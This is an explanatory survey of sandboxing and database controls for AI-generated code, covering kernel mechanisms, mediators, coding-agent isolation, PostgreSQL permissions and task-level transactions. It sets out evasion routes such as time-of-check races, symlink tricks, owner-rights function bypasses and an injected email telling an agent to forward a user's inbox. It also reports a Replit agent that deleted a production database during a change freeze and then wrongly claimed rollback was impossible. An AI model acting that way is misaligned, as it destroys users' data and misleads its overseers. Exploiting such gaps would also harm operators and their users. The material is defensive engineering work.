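Seccomp, short for secure computing, entered Linux in 2005 as a way to run untrusted calculations on shared computers. The original version let a process do almost nothing except read and write files that were already open, and exit. A later version lets a process install a filter, a short program that the kernel runs at the start of every system call. The filter can refuse all calls to `openat`, which opens files, or only those whose flags specify write access. It cannot check which file is being opened, because the path is passed as a pointer and the filter cannot follow pointers. Filters are most useful against calls that a program should never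 make, such as loading a module into the kernel. A process cannot remove its filter, and every process it starts inherits the filter.

With Landlock, a process gives the kernel a list of folders and the operations it may perform in each. The kernel applies the list to that process and all its descendants, which can add restrictions but never lift them. It checks each file access after following the path, so it checks the same file that it opens. Landlock's network rules are cruder because they cover TCP ports but not hosts. A program that may use port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, can use it to reach any host. Wang and Zheng (2026) point out in *Sandlock* that the rules do not cover UDP or ICMP, two other network protocols.

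Google's gVisor handles the program's system calls in a substitute kernel, which runs as an ordinary process. When the sales program calls `openat`, gVisor reads the path and finds the file in its own view of the file system. It also has its own network code, and it makes only a much smaller set of calls to the real kernel. The program therefore can't directly reach a flaw in how Linux handles some rarely used call. OpenAI used gVisor in 2021 to run the programs that its first Codex model wrote for the HumanEval benchmark. The drawback is that gVisor has to imitate Linux closely. Wang and Zheng fault it for slower system calls and for trouble with build tools that depend on details of the real kernel.

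Amazon's Firecracker runs the program in a small virtual machine with its own complete Linux kernel and a handful of simulated devices. All four steps of the file write happen inside that machine. The host receives a request to change certain disk blocks and can't tell which file they belong to without interpreting the disk's format. For the upload, the host receives packets, which a firewall can filter by address. Firecracker is therefore poorly suited to enforcing a rule about report.csv, but it provides a strong outer layer of isolation, because a program that takes over its own kernel is still inside the virtual machine.

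### A correct check on the wrong value

Some rules are too complicated for the kernel's built-in mechanisms, such as permitting one host by name or asking the manager before an upload. Designers have long handled such rules by pausing the program and sending the request to a separate process for a decision. In *Traps and Pitfalls*, Garfinkel (2003) described what went wrong with Janus, a sandbox of this kind that he had helped build and rebuild. A small kernel module stopped the program at each sensitive call. An ordinary process then examined the call and allowed or denied it. If the call was allowed, the kernel carried on with the original call.

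The gap between the answer and the original call allows a time-of-check race. Suppose the sales program has two threads, which are streams of instructions that run at the same time and share memory.

1. The first thread calls `openat` with a pointer to the text "reports/report.csv".
2. The kernel pauses that thread. The mediator reads the text, finds the path on its list and answers "allow".
3. The second thread, which is still running, replaces the text with the path of a forbidden file.
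4. The kernel resumes the first thread's call, copies the path from memory and opens the forbidden file.

The mediator checked one path and the kernel used another. Separate processes can cause the same mismatch if they share memory. Plain numbers such as the flags are safe because the program passes them in processor registers, which the kernel saves as the call begins. A model that has misunderstood its task is very unlikely to trigger this race by accident, but a hostile library or generator could do so deliberately. The mediator's log would then show an approved write to report.csv.

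In Janus, the kernel module copied the path into kernel memory at the start of the call, and both the mediator and the kernel then used that copy, which closed the gap for arguments. The copying code made up about a quarter of the module. Because system calls could now fetch arguments from kernel memory, a mistake in that code might have given an untrusted program access to the kernel's data. Threads also share their current folder and their descriptors, and one thread could change these while the mediator was checking another's call. Garfinkel had no good solution to that, and Janus refused to run programs with several threads. Few Linux programs had several threads in 2003, but today that rule would exclude much of what a coding agent runs.

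Systrace, a similar tool from 2002, had related problems. In a slide on its history, the OpenBSD operating-system project lists race conditions in calls whose arguments contain further pointers, and says the tool was hard to use well. OpenBSD never managed to make it mandatory. Systrace's one success was sandboxing the part of OpenSSH, the remote-login program, that runs before a user has logged in.

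### A mediator that makes the call itself

The more thorough remedy is never to resume the original call. *Ostia* (Garfinkel, Pfaff and Rosenblum, 2004) describes a sandbox in which a kernel module refuses every call the program makes to open a file or connection. A trusted process, called the agent (in the older sense of a program that acts for another), opens files on the program's behalf.

When the sales program tries to open report.csv, the kernel diverts the call to a small library inside the program. The library sends the path in a message to the agent, which then has its own copy in memory that the program cannot access. The agent checks this copy, opens the file and passes the open descriptor back through a local socket. The program then writes the totals to the file directly. A second thread can still change the original path, but this doesn't affect which file the agent opens.

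Ostia's library does not need to be trustworthy, which is unusual for code that takes part in mediation. If a program skips the library and makes a system call directly, the kernel module blocks the call. Checks placed in the standard library through which programs normally reach the kernel lack this protection. *User Level Infrastructure for System Call Interposition* (Jain and Sekar, 2000) warns against relying on them, since a program can make system calls with its own instructions. Newer tools avoid slow switches into the kernel by rewriting a program's system-call instructions to jump straight to the mediator. However, *System Call Interposition Without Compromise* (Jacobs, Gülmez and colleagues) notes that these tools may miss some of those instructions. A sandbox that relied on rewriting alone would therefore lack complete mediation.

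Ostia moved most of the work out of the kernel. Its kernel module had about 200 lines of code, against 1,400 for the module in J2, the version of Janus that Garfinkel and colleagues used for comparison. They wrote Ostia's module in a few days, while J2's took them many weeks. Ostia also ran programs with several threads, because each thread had its own agent and the agents sent each other changes to the current folder.

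The slowdown depended on how often a program opened files. Opening one file took 3.9 microseconds without a sandbox, 20.4 under J2 and 31.2 under Ostia. Compressing audio and serving web pages slowed by half a percent at most, because these programs open relatively few files. Unpacking and compiling a small program took 24.5% longer under Ostia and 8.1% longer under J2. Garfinkel and colleagues called compiling a pathological case in 2004, but coding agents do it routinely, so that worst case is now closer to the typical one. J2 was much slower with many processes, because all of them waited for a single monitor. A million file openings divided among 100 processes took 376 seconds under J2 and 32 under Ostia.

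### Links, host names and inherited handles

Copying the path keeps its text from changing, but the same path can lead to different files at different times. A symbolic link is a file system entry that redirects to another path. If report.csv is a link, another process can point it to a different file after the check. Garfinkel describes several attempts to prevent this in Janus by forbidding calls. A ban on creating links to forbidden files did not stop a program from moving existing links. When the ban was extended to moving links, a program could still rename a folder that contained one. Refusing to open links was not enough either, because the refusal applied only to the last part of a path, and any folder earlier in the path could also be a link.

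A program can open a path safely by going through it one folder at a time and checking each part before moving to the next, but few programs do this. Ostia's agent opens every file itself, so it can use this method for all of them. Garfinkel and colleagues say that delegation alone does not prevent races, because an agent that opened files carelessly would have the same races as any other careless program. Landlock avoids this problem because the kernel applies the rule to the file it has actually reached.

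Network names have a similar weakness. The policy may allow "the reports service", but `connect` takes a numeric address. If the mediator looks up the name for its check and the program looks it up again to connect, whoever controls the name can change the address in between. Sandlock, the sandbox that Wang and Zheng built, looks up each permitted name once, at the start, and makes the program use that address until it exits. As a result, the policy can't include wildcard rules, such as allowing every host under one company's domain, and the program can't reach a service that moves to a new address during a long task. Many customers of one hosting company may also share an address, so a program that connects to a permitted address may still reach the wrong recipient.

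Ostia checks a program when the program obtains a descriptor but doesn't check later reads and writes, which is the main reason its overhead is tolerable. Landlock's file rules work the same way. The protection therefore depends on where each descriptor came from. A new process inherits its parent's open descriptors, so if a sandbox starts the sales program from an office assistant that has an open connection to the customer database, the sales program may inherit that connection without any check. Ostia starts the first process with only the standard channels for input, output and error messages. Processes can also pass descriptors to each other through local sockets. In Garfinkel's example, one sandboxed process has sensitive data and no network access, and another has network access and no sensitive data. If they can exchange descriptors, the sensitive data can reach the network.

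An open descriptor also stores an earlier approval, the hazard Saltzer and Schroeder warned about. After the operator withdraws access to the reports folder, the sales program can still write to any file it has already opened until somebody closes the descriptor or stops the program.

Another fault in Janus came from keeping its own record of what each descriptor was. The record missed one of the calls that copy descriptors, so a program could cause Janus to treat one type of connection as another and approve a forbidden use. Experienced Unix programmers wrote that code and several other people read it, but nobody found the error until a rewrite years later. Garfinkel advised asking the kernel for such facts every time instead of keeping a duplicate. He gave the same advice about path names, after an early version of Janus had worked them out itself and got some wrong.

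### Fixed rules and run-time decisions in Sandlock

Sandlock adapts these ideas to commands that AI agents run on a developer's own computer. It needs no administrator rights or special kernel module, because Linux now includes the parts that researchers once had to add. Wang and Zheng divide the policy's rules by when they can be evaluated. Sandlock gives rules whose result doesn't depend on what the program does to Landlock or a seccomp filter before the program starts. If a rule depends on something known only during the run, such as a destination address, the filter pauses the call and notifies a supervisor, an ordinary process outside the sandbox. If neither layer can check a call without a race condition, Sandlock refuses it.

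The sales program's access to the reports folder follows a fixed rule, so the kernel checks it. The supervisor checks the upload, because Landlock has no rules for hosts.

1. The program calls `connect` with a pointer to an address. The seccomp filter pauses the calling thread and notifies the supervisor.
2. The supervisor copies the address out of the program's memory once. It also confirms that the paused thread still exists, so that it does not read from some other process by mistake.
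3. It compares its copy with the list of permitted destinations.
4. If the address is on the list, the supervisor obtains a duplicate of the program's socket and connects it, using the copy it has just checked.
5. The program receives the result. Its own socket is now connected, because both descriptors refer to the same socket, and the kernel never runs the original call.

This is Ostia's remedy built from standard parts. However, Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)*, the manual page for the notification mechanism, describes it as "explicitly not intended as a method implementing security policy". The danger arises when a supervisor inspects a call and then tells the kernel to continue with it, because the kernel reads the pointers again, which brings back the race that Garfinkel described. Sandlock's handling of `connect` seems sound despite the warning, because its supervisor performs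 the operation itself.

Starting a new program is harder because `execve` replaces the calling process, and no other process can make the call on its behalf. Ostia needed an extra kernel function for this case. Sandlock lets the original call continue, but before the host inspects the command's arguments, Sandlock freezes every thread and process that could change the memory holding them. If it can't freeze them all, it refuses the call. This protection is more fragile than copying because it depends on finding every thread and process that shares the memory. Wang and Zheng treat the arguments only as a hint about what the agent is doing, since hostile code can rename a forbidden tool or write its own version.

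The host can use the hint to tighten a policy partway through a task. For example, an agent may need to reach a package registry to install a spreadsheet library, and then only the reports service to run the sales program. When the supervisor receives the call that starts the second program, the host can remove the registry from the permitted destinations, which a policy fixed for the whole run could not do.

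Sandlock can also send web requests through a local proxy that checks the method, host and path, for instance to allow only posts to one page of the reports service. For encrypted traffic, the program must trust a certificate that Sandlock supplies; otherwise only the address rules apply. File writes can go to a separate layer that the operator keeps or discards when the program ends. Discarding it after a failed run would undo the write to report.csv, but not the upload. Wang and Zheng suggest holding back web requests until the operator approves the run, but leave that to future work.

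### Sandlock's measurements and exclusions

Wang and Zheng ran their evaluation, which they call preliminary, on a single computer with a laptop processor. A trivial command took about 6 milliseconds from start to finish in Sandlock, and the sandbox accounted for about 5 of those. Docker took roughly 44 times as long. As with Monty's fast start, this speed matters mainly to agents that start a new sandbox for each short command.

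Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, handled 75,200 write requests per second under Sandlock and 75,500 with no sandbox. Docker reached about 76% of the unsandboxed speed. This test used Sandlock's default fixed rules, so the supervisor did almost no work. When the supervisor handled the network traffic, a short message and its reply took 55 microseconds instead of 20, while Docker took 19. The extra 35 microseconds would be negligible in a call to a language model, which takes at least a tenth of a second, but a program that exchanges thousands of small messages with a local database would slow down noticeably.

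There is less evidence on security. Wang and Zheng ran ten tests, such as reading a file outside the permitted folders, connecting to an unlisted host and starting too many processes, and Sandlock followed the policy in all ten. None of the tests involved changing an argument during a check or attacking the supervisor in any other way. Sandlock's freedom from races is therefore inferred from its design, and Janus shows that mistakes in this kind of code can go unnoticed for a long time. Wang also works for Multikernel Technologies, the company behind Sandlock, so outside testing would help.

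Wang and Zheng trust the Linux kernel, the supervisor and the software that runs the agent. They do not try to defend against flaws in the kernel, attackers who already have administrator rights, deliberate exhaustion of the kernel's resources, or side channels, which leak information through indirect signs such as timing. Sandlock has about 7,000 lines of code, few enough for a determined reviewer to read, but the kernel is far too large for that. The supervisor enforces the memory limit by counting requests for memory, which misses some kinds of growth. This is good enough for a buggy program but not for one designed to exhaust the machine. For hostile programs from several customers on one computer, Wang and Zheng recommend a small Firecracker-style virtual machine instead.

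Sandlock requires Linux 6.12 or later because older kernels lack some of the Landlock rules it uses. On an older kernel, it does not start. That will annoy some users, but if it ran anyway, it would silently enforce less than its policy specifies.

### Sandboxing in eleven coding agents

Most people use whatever sandbox comes with their coding agent. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven agents as of July 2026, using a circulated copy for Claude Code.

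| Agent | Isolation | How the user gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | Operating-system sandbox on Linux, macOS and Windows | Built in |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | Operating-system sandbox on the same three systems, with Docker and gVisor among the options on Linux | Built in |
| OpenHands | Docker or another container, or a remote machine | Built in |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Operating-system sandbox on Linux and macOS | On request |
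| Mini-SWE-Agent | Docker, Singularity or Bubblewrap | By choosing one of them |
| Hermes (Nous Research) | A container or remote machine | By choosing one; local commands have none |
| Pi | Operating-system sandbox or small virtual machine | By adding an extension |
| Mistral Vibe, OpenCode, Aider, OpenClaw | None | |

On Linux, Codex CLI uses Bubblewrap, a tool that starts a program in namespaces, which are private views of the file system, the network and the list of running processes. The program can't open a folder that is missing from its view, and if the view has no outside network connection, `connect` can't reach an outside server. Landlock remains in Codex CLI only as a fallback for older setups. On macOS, the agent uses Seatbelt, the system's own sandbox, and on Windows it starts commands with reduced rights.

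Codex CLI also keeps some folders read-only even when they are inside a folder the agent may change. One is `.git`, where the version-control program Git keeps its data and settings. These can include commands that Git runs automatically, so a sandboxed program that could edit them might later run its own code outside the sandbox. Garfinkel called these indirect paths to a resource. Gemini CLI guards against another by removing passwords and access keys from the settings that each command inherits.

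The July results do not support what Barbaste and colleagues had suspected from an earlier, smaller comparison, that only the largest projects had the resources to build sandboxes for all three systems. Hermes and OpenCode are both very large and have no operating-system isolation of their own. Such isolation takes thousands of lines of code, but projects choose whether to build it. Pi's developers defend leaving it out, arguing that users could easily mistake a partial sandbox inside the agent's own process for a real security boundary. The Python filters support their point about partial sandboxes, but it doesn't apply to isolation that the kernel enforces.

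Several agents without isolation rely on checking the text of commands. OpenCode parses each shell command, works out which files it names and asks the user before touching anything outside the project folder. By default, it runs commands inside the project without asking. These checks don't cover the system calls that a Python script makes after a command starts it.

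## How can every database call be checked?

A sandbox can permit or refuse a connection to the company database, but that decision does not determine what the program does with the connection. Once step (a) of the sales program has connected, it could send either of these statements in SQL, the language that most databases use:

```
SELECT region, SUM(amount) FROM orders WHERE quarter = '2026-Q3' GROUP BY region;
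DELETE FROM orders;
```

The first query produces the totals for the report, and the second deletes every order. At the system-call level, both are only bytes on an approved connection, so a check has to read SQL to tell them apart. It often needs to see the data too, because `DELETE FROM orders WHERE amount < 100` might remove three orders or three million. Much of the checking therefore happens inside the database.

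### Credentials and roles

As with the host functions described earlier, the operator can start by keeping the database password away from the generated program. A broker, a trusted process outside the sandbox, holds the password and logs in to the database. The program sends its query to the broker over a local channel and gets rows back. If each sandbox has its own channel, the broker can identify the user from the channel without relying on anything the program sends. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar design for network requests, in which a local proxy has a list of permitted hosts and separate routes for credentials.

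A broker that forwards everything would also forward `DELETE FROM orders`, so it should log in under an account that can do very little. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, calls such an account a role. The operator grants each role particular operations on particular tables, or even columns:

```
GRANT SELECT (tenant_id, region, quarter, amount) ON orders TO tenant7_reports;
```

This role can only read four columns of the orders table, so the DELETE fails. *Row Security Policies*, a section of the PostgreSQL manual, gives an example in which a user called Alice may read every column of a password table except the passwords. Her query for the whole table fails with "permission denied", but it works when she lists the permitted columns by name. A learned program that requests all columns by default will get the same error and have to rewrite its query.

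The broker must log in as the restricted role. If it logs in as an administrator and then switches roles with `SET ROLE`, the program can send `RESET ROLE` and switch back.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025, a coding agent with too much access deleted a live database. The database held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr, a software business community. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had spent nine days building an app with the agent on Replit, a platform for writing and hosting software. He had ordered a freeze on changes and repeated his instructions in eleven warnings in capital letters. He had assumed that the preview and development versions of the app had separate databases, but a single database served both development and the live app, and the agent had direct access to it.

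Fortune (2025) reports that the agent, when questioned, said it had panicked after some queries came back empty, though a model's account of its own motives is weak evidence. It also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself. Whatever the cause, the eleven warnings did not prevent the deletion, which a role without write access to the production database would have stopped.

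Replit's chief executive responded by announcing automatic separation of development and production databases. Replit's documentation now says that the agent cannot modify the production database and reads it through a replica, a read-only copy. The agent's sessions and the published app both find their database through the `DATABASE_URL` variable, but in the agent's sessions that variable points to the development database.

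The agent can still affect production indirectly. If it drops a column from the development database, the same change reaches production when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval, but this helps only if the user reads the warning. Publishing doesn't copy grants, so a developer who restricts roles in development must do it again in production. The separation applies only to databases that Replit manages, so the developer still has to choose a restricted role for an outside database.

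### Views and row-level security

Grants on tables and columns can't limit access to particular rows. Suppose a hosted service stores many client companies' orders together in the orders table. Each row has a `tenant_id`, and the manager's company is tenant 7.

One solution is a view, a stored query that programs can use as if it were a table:

```
CREATE VIEW my_orders WITH (security_barrier) AS
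  SELECT region, quarter, amount FROM orders WHERE tenant_id = 7;
```

The operator gives the role access to `my_orders` and withdraws its access to `orders`. CYBERTEC's *View permissions and row-level security in PostgreSQL* explains that this works because the database checks access to the underlying table with the rights of the view's owner. The view is safe only with the `security_barrier` option. Without it, PostgreSQL may reorder the conditions to save time and run a function from the program's query on rows before the tenant condition removes them. If that function puts its input into an error message, the program can read another company's order.

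A separate view for every tenant and table is a lot to maintain. Row-level security attaches the rule to the table instead:

```
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY tenant7_orders ON orders TO tenant7_reports
  USING (tenant_id = 7);
```

The program sends the same query as before, and PostgreSQL treats it as if it had an extra condition:

```
SELECT region, SUM(amount) FROM orders
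WHERE tenant_id = 7 AND quarter = '2026-Q3' GROUP BY region;
```

PostgreSQL checks each row against the row security policy before applying the query's own conditions. Only functions marked as leakproof, which are guaranteed not to reveal their inputs, can run before this check. Once row security is on, an ordinary role that no policy covers gets no rows.

Many services use one policy for all tenants and compare `tenant_id` with a session variable that the application sets. This is unsafe for AI-generated code that can run any SQL, because the code can change the variable with a `SET` statement. PostgreSQL also combines policies with OR by default, so a policy added later for another purpose can widen access. The operator can prevent this by marking the tenant policy as restrictive, which makes PostgreSQL combine it with AND, though at least one permissive policy must still admit the row.

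The following table shows how other statements behave under the tenant policy, assuming the operator has carelessly granted the role every right on the tables involved.

| What the program sends | Result |
|---|---|
| A join of `orders` with `customers` | The policy filters the orders but not the customers |
| `DELETE FROM orders` | All of tenant 7's orders are gone, and other tenants' orders remain |
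| `TRUNCATE orders` | The table is empty for every tenant |
| A call to a stored procedure that runs with the table owner's rights | The procedure can read and change every tenant's orders |

The gap in the join is easy to miss in testing because an ordinary join returns only customers who match one of tenant 7's orders. An outer join also keeps customers without a match, so it returns every tenant's customers, as does a plain query on the customers table. Every table with tenant data needs its own policy, and new tables have row security off by default.

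The policy limits an unfiltered DELETE to the tenant's own rows, but the tenant's program can still delete all of those. It would have made no difference in Lemkin's case, because all the rows belonged to the app that the agent was working on. Only withholding the right to delete prevents such a deletion. `TRUNCATE`, which empties a table in one operation, ignores row policies and needs a separate permission that learned code should not have.

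Stored procedures and functions are a less obvious way around the policy. Suppose a developer wrote a function `region_totals(quarter)` and set it to run with its owner's rights, using PostgreSQL's `SECURITY DEFINER` option. Table owners normally bypass row security, so the sales program would get totals for all tenants. The operator can force the policies to apply to the owner too, but PostgreSQL then applies the policies that cover the owner, not the caller. The policy above names only `tenant7_reports`, so the function would find no rows. It is better to run the function with the caller's rights or to write the tenant condition into it. Views cause the same problem, and *Add support for security invoker views* (Rasheed) describes an option that applies the row policies of the view's user instead of its owner's.

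An app can bypass its own policies in the same way if it logs in as the owner of its tables. The sample production connection string in Replit's documentation uses a role called `neondb_owner`. If that role owns the tables, row policies won't restrict the app's queries unless the developer forces the policies to apply to the owner, and even forced policies don't restrict superusers.

Learned code also shouldn't be able to define functions or triggers, because other users may run them without meaning to. PostgreSQL's manual warns that these features let users "Trojan horse others with relative ease" and recommends tight control over who can define objects.

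Row security usually filters out forbidden rows without raising an error. In the manual's example, when Alice tries to rename the administrator, the database reports `UPDATE 0` and changes nothing. A learned program might mistake an empty result for missing data and try to repair it, much as Replit's agent reportedly did when its queries returned nothing. It would be safer for the broker to return an error message.

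Time-of-check races can occur here too. In another of the manual's examples, a policy looks up each user's clearance in a second table. An administrator lowers Mallory's clearance and, in the same transaction, writes a secret into a row that Mallory could read with her old clearance. Meanwhile, Mallory sends a query that tries to lock this row. Her query waits for the transaction to finish and then fetches the new contents, but it still uses her old clearance, so she sees the secret. The rule `tenant_id = 7` doesn't have this problem because it depends only on the row being read.

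### Parsed queries, fixed queries and limits

An operator may want rules that grants and row policies can't express conveniently, such as a ban on certain joins. The broker can parse each query into a syntax tree and compare the tree with an allow list. For the sales report, the list might permit a single SELECT statement that uses the orders table and the function `SUM`. This works better for SQL than for Python, because a query has to name its tables and can't reach others through reflection. But the broker has to examine the whole tree. PostgreSQL accepts this statement, for example:

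```
WITH gone AS (DELETE FROM orders RETURNING *) SELECT COUNT(*) FROM gone;
```

This query looks like a request for a count, but it deletes every order that the role is allowed to delete. A SELECT can also call a function that writes to the database. The broker's parser must follow the same grammar as the database, and the broker should generate the SQL it sends from the syntax tree it checked. If it forwards the original text, any difference between the two parsers can let a forbidden query through.

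*Every Software as an Agent* (Xu, 2025) proposes letting a model write code that runs inside a live application, with access to its memory and databases. Xu's suggested safeguards include scanning for unauthorised database writes and saving a snapshot before risky updates, but the prototype had neither. Five models attempted ten tasks in a music player and a text editor, such as raising the volume, and each completed between six and eight. Xu rates the design as less safe than agents that use predefined functions or operate the screen.

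With typed query functions, the program doesn't write SQL. The host function `query_orders` from the Monty example runs a fixed query with a blank for the quarter. The broker sends the quarter separately from the query's text, so the database never interprets it as SQL. The tenant number is not an argument, because the broker already knows whose program is calling. However, someone has to write a function for each kind of question, and there may not be one for a manager who wants returns by product. Analysts with open-ended questions will therefore need free-form SQL under a restricted role with row security.

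Permitted queries can still overload the database. If a program joins a million-row orders table with itself without a matching condition, the database must process a trillion pairs of rows. A cap on the number of rows returned doesn't help when the query computes a sum, because the database must finish adding before it can return any rows. The operator therefore needs a time limit too. PostgreSQL's `statement_timeout` setting provides one, but a program that can run arbitrary SQL can turn it off, so the broker should time queries itself and cancel those that run too long.

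### Totals that reveal one person's salary

Sometimes a user is allowed to see a total but not the individual values behind it. Row security can't enforce this, because a query that can read salaries to add them up can also print each one. The operator can instead provide a function that runs with its owner's rights and returns only the total.

Suppose `salary_total(hired_before)` adds up the salaries of a team's members hired before a given date. It returns 500,000 for all ten members and 440,000 for an earlier date that excludes the newest member. The newest member therefore earns 60,000, although both calls were allowed and neither returned an individual salary. A program can make thousands of such calls in a loop and work out the whole payroll.

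A common countermeasure is a minimum group size, such as five people. It doesn't help here, because the groups have ten and nine members. The broker could also refuse any query whose group nearly matches an earlier query's group. It would then have to keep a query history for every user, and two users could still pool their answers. Combinations of many queries can isolate one person even when no two groups are nearly the same, and a rule strict enough to prevent that would block many harmless queries. Alternatively, the operator could publish only fixed totals, such as one figure per department per year, and answer no other queries.

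Differential privacy adds random noise to each answer, enough to hide any one person's contribution. In the standard method for sums, the average size of the noise is

```
(largest change one person can make to the total) / ε
```

where ε is a number that the operator chooses, and smaller values give stronger protection. If the system treats every salary as at most 200,000 and ε is 1, the average error is 200,000. That makes the answer useless for a team whose total is 500,000. For a company with 10,000 employees and a payroll of 500 million, the same error is only 0.04%. Fresh noise averages out over repeated queries, so each answer uses up part of a fixed privacy budget. Once the budget is gone, the system has to stop answering or accept weaker protection, and a careless loop in a learned program could exhaust it within seconds.

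### Changes that wait for approval

Database transactions let a broker check a change after it is made but before anyone else can see it. The process works as follows.

1. The broker opens a transaction and forwards the program's statements.
2. The database carries them out. The program can read its own changes, while other users still see the old data.
3. The database reports how many rows each statement affected, for example `DELETE 48210`.
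4. A person or a rule decides whether that is reasonable for the task, and the broker tells the database to commit the changes or roll them back.

The broker has to block any attempt by the program to commit the transaction itself. Even a crude rule, such as rolling back any task that deletes more than a hundred rows, would probably have saved Lemkin's data if the agent had worked through a broker. The main drawback is that changed rows stay locked until someone approves or rejects the changes, so a manager who is at lunch can hold up everyone else who needs to update those orders.

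Database branches avoid the locks. Neon, which hosts PostgreSQL databases and has supplied them to Replit, can create a branch of a database as it stood at a chosen moment, typically within the past seven days, without copying all the data. The agent could make its changes on a branch while production keeps running. But after approval, someone has to apply the changes to production, where the orders may have changed by then.

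A database transaction can't undo the upload in step (d). Chen and colleagues' system, Cordon, extends the idea of a transaction to an agent's whole task. It applies file changes to a shadow copy of the workspace and puts outgoing messages in a queue. It also records which results were used in which later files and messages. At the end of the task, it checks everything together, then either applies the changes and releases the messages or discards them all.

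Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows, each containing a harmful step, such as sending out a secret or deleting a large number of files. An agent with no protection carried out the harmful step in all 45. Stand-ins for existing defences, such as command rules and output filters, stopped 14, noticed 5 only afterwards and missed 26. Cordon caught all 45 in time. However, Chen and colleagues designed the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for and built the stand-ins themselves, which makes the result less impressive.

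The delay was moderate, with the average task taking 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6 when the test approved every held action. Fixed policies made the decisions, so the experiment measured the delay but not how well people would decide. People may decide poorly, since Anthropic's testers stopped about one dangerous command in seven. In 15 trials with failed agent steps, Cordon's rollback restored the workspace files in about 4 milliseconds, and the agent could continue its work every time. With the version-control tool Git, the agent could continue in at most 12 trials, because Git does not restore all file permissions. But the shadow copy does not include an SQL database on another server, so the operator would still need the database's own transactions.

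*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis et al., 2026) sorts the effects of an agent's actions by whether they can be undone. It holds back emails and payments until the task commits, but lets database writes happen immediately and reverses them if the task fails. Other users can therefore see a change, and may act on it, before it is reversed. To keep agents from overwriting each other's work, *Atomix* lets a task commit only after earlier tasks that touch the same data have finished.

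Mohammadi and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 on 30 customer-service tasks for a simulated shop and gave each tool call a 30% chance of failing. With Atomix, 17 tasks (57%) ended successfully and left no stray changes. Checkpoint replay, which returns the agent to a saved state and reruns it from there, succeeded on 16 tasks, while most other recovery methods succeeded on 0% to 7%. Atomix has a clearer advantage for effects that cannot be reversed. In a separate test, it blocked all 500 emails that should not have gone out and released all 500 valid ones.

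These results depend on developers labelling each tool correctly. If a label leaves out some of the data that a tool changes, Atomix may allow conflicting changes. The faults in the experiment were technical, such as timeouts and lost replies. Atomix doesn't check whether a change makes sense, although developers can add their own check before the commit. Without one, Atomix will commit a `DELETE FROM orders` if it runs successfully.

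## Who decides what to allow when the program is not known in advance?

A policy for the sales report is easy to write because the operator knows in advance that the program will need one table, one folder and one service. A policy for a coding agent is harder to write because the agent may get a new task every hour, and neither the operator nor the model can predict at the start of a task which files and servers it will involve.

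*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) uses the file `.bashrc` as an example. It holds commands that run each time a user opens a shell. If the user asks the agent to add a folder to the shell's search path, the agent has to append a line to this file. If the user asks for a correction to a README, the agent has no reason to change the file, and an added line might be an attacker's way of running code later. A fixed policy, which Joos and Pradel call "too loose, too tight, or both", has to treat both tasks alike. To let every task succeed, it must allow, during each task, everything that any task needs. If the operator tightens it, some tasks fail.

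### Rules written in advance

An allow list names the permitted operations and refuses the rest. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a rule language with the opposite default, in which an action goes ahead unless a rule catches it. Each rule names an event, the conditions to check when it occurs, and a response. For step (d) of the sales program, a rule might look like this:

```
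rule @inspect_upload
trigger HttpPost
check !is_reports_service
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Before any post, the software runs `is_reports_service`, a short Python test supplied by the rule's author. If the destination is not the reports service, the software asks the user. A rule can also stop the agent, run a preset action or have the model reconsider its plan. For code, the tests take about 3 milliseconds.

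Wang and colleagues wrote 25 rules for RedCode-Exec, a benchmark that gives coding agents 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of those attempts. Wang and colleagues inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless. Most of the unflagged programs didn't contain the fault the instruction had asked for. The rules were based on the benchmark's descriptions of the risks, so the test provides little evidence about risks that a rule's author has not thought of.

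OpenAI's o1, a language model, also wrote a set of rules after reading a tenth of the cases. Its rules caught 87.26% of the risky code in the remaining cases. Some failed because o1 had listed only the sensitive files named in its examples. In a parallel test with a simulated household robot, an instruction to avoid harmful pouring became a ban on all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Rules written by a model can therefore be too loose or too strict in the same ways as rules written by people.

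Joos and Pradel later translated the hand-written rules for an agent that works through shell commands. One rule refused every call to Python, which coding agents use constantly, and 25.87% of the agent's harmless tool calls failed. This is partly because the original rules often leave the decision to a person, whereas Joos and Pradel had the software refuse automatically. When attacks came from a malicious tool, 89.41% succeeded, because nothing in the call to the tool looked wrong.

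Users who write their own allow lists tend to make them too loose. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. It counts 5% who allow any command and another 43% who allow anything that starts an interpreter such as Python, which has much the same effect. These users probably wanted to stop the permission prompts, and an interpreter rule stops most of them at once.

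### Rules derived from the task

If the needed permissions depend on the task, the system can write a new policy for each task. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the policy from the user's request before it reads any outside material. The policy lists permitted tools and restricts their arguments. An ordinary program then checks each call against the policy, applies prohibitions before permissions, and refuses any call that no rule mentions.

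The first policy is often too narrow, because the agent learns what the task involves while working on it. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to do whatever is listed in Alice's to-do email.

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes three more permissions: to read mail, to look up the account and to post.
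3. The agent learns that the account is called "alice". The model proposes to restrict posts to that account.
4. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the model falls for it, it proposes permission to send email.

Progent treats step 3 differently from steps 2 and 4. Write A(P) for the set of calls that policy P allows. A proposed policy P′ narrows P if

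```
A(P′) ⊆ A(P)
```

that is, if P′ allows no call that P refuses. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can ever be true, looks for a call that breaks this condition. If there is none, as in step 3, Progent applies the change at once. Otherwise the change is an expansion, and someone or something has to approve it. Between approvals the set of permitted calls can only shrink, whatever the model has read. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement.

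The solver can't distinguish step 2 from step 4 because both expand permissions and come from the text of an email. Progent guarantees that no permission grows without approval, but the approver still has to recognise the attack.

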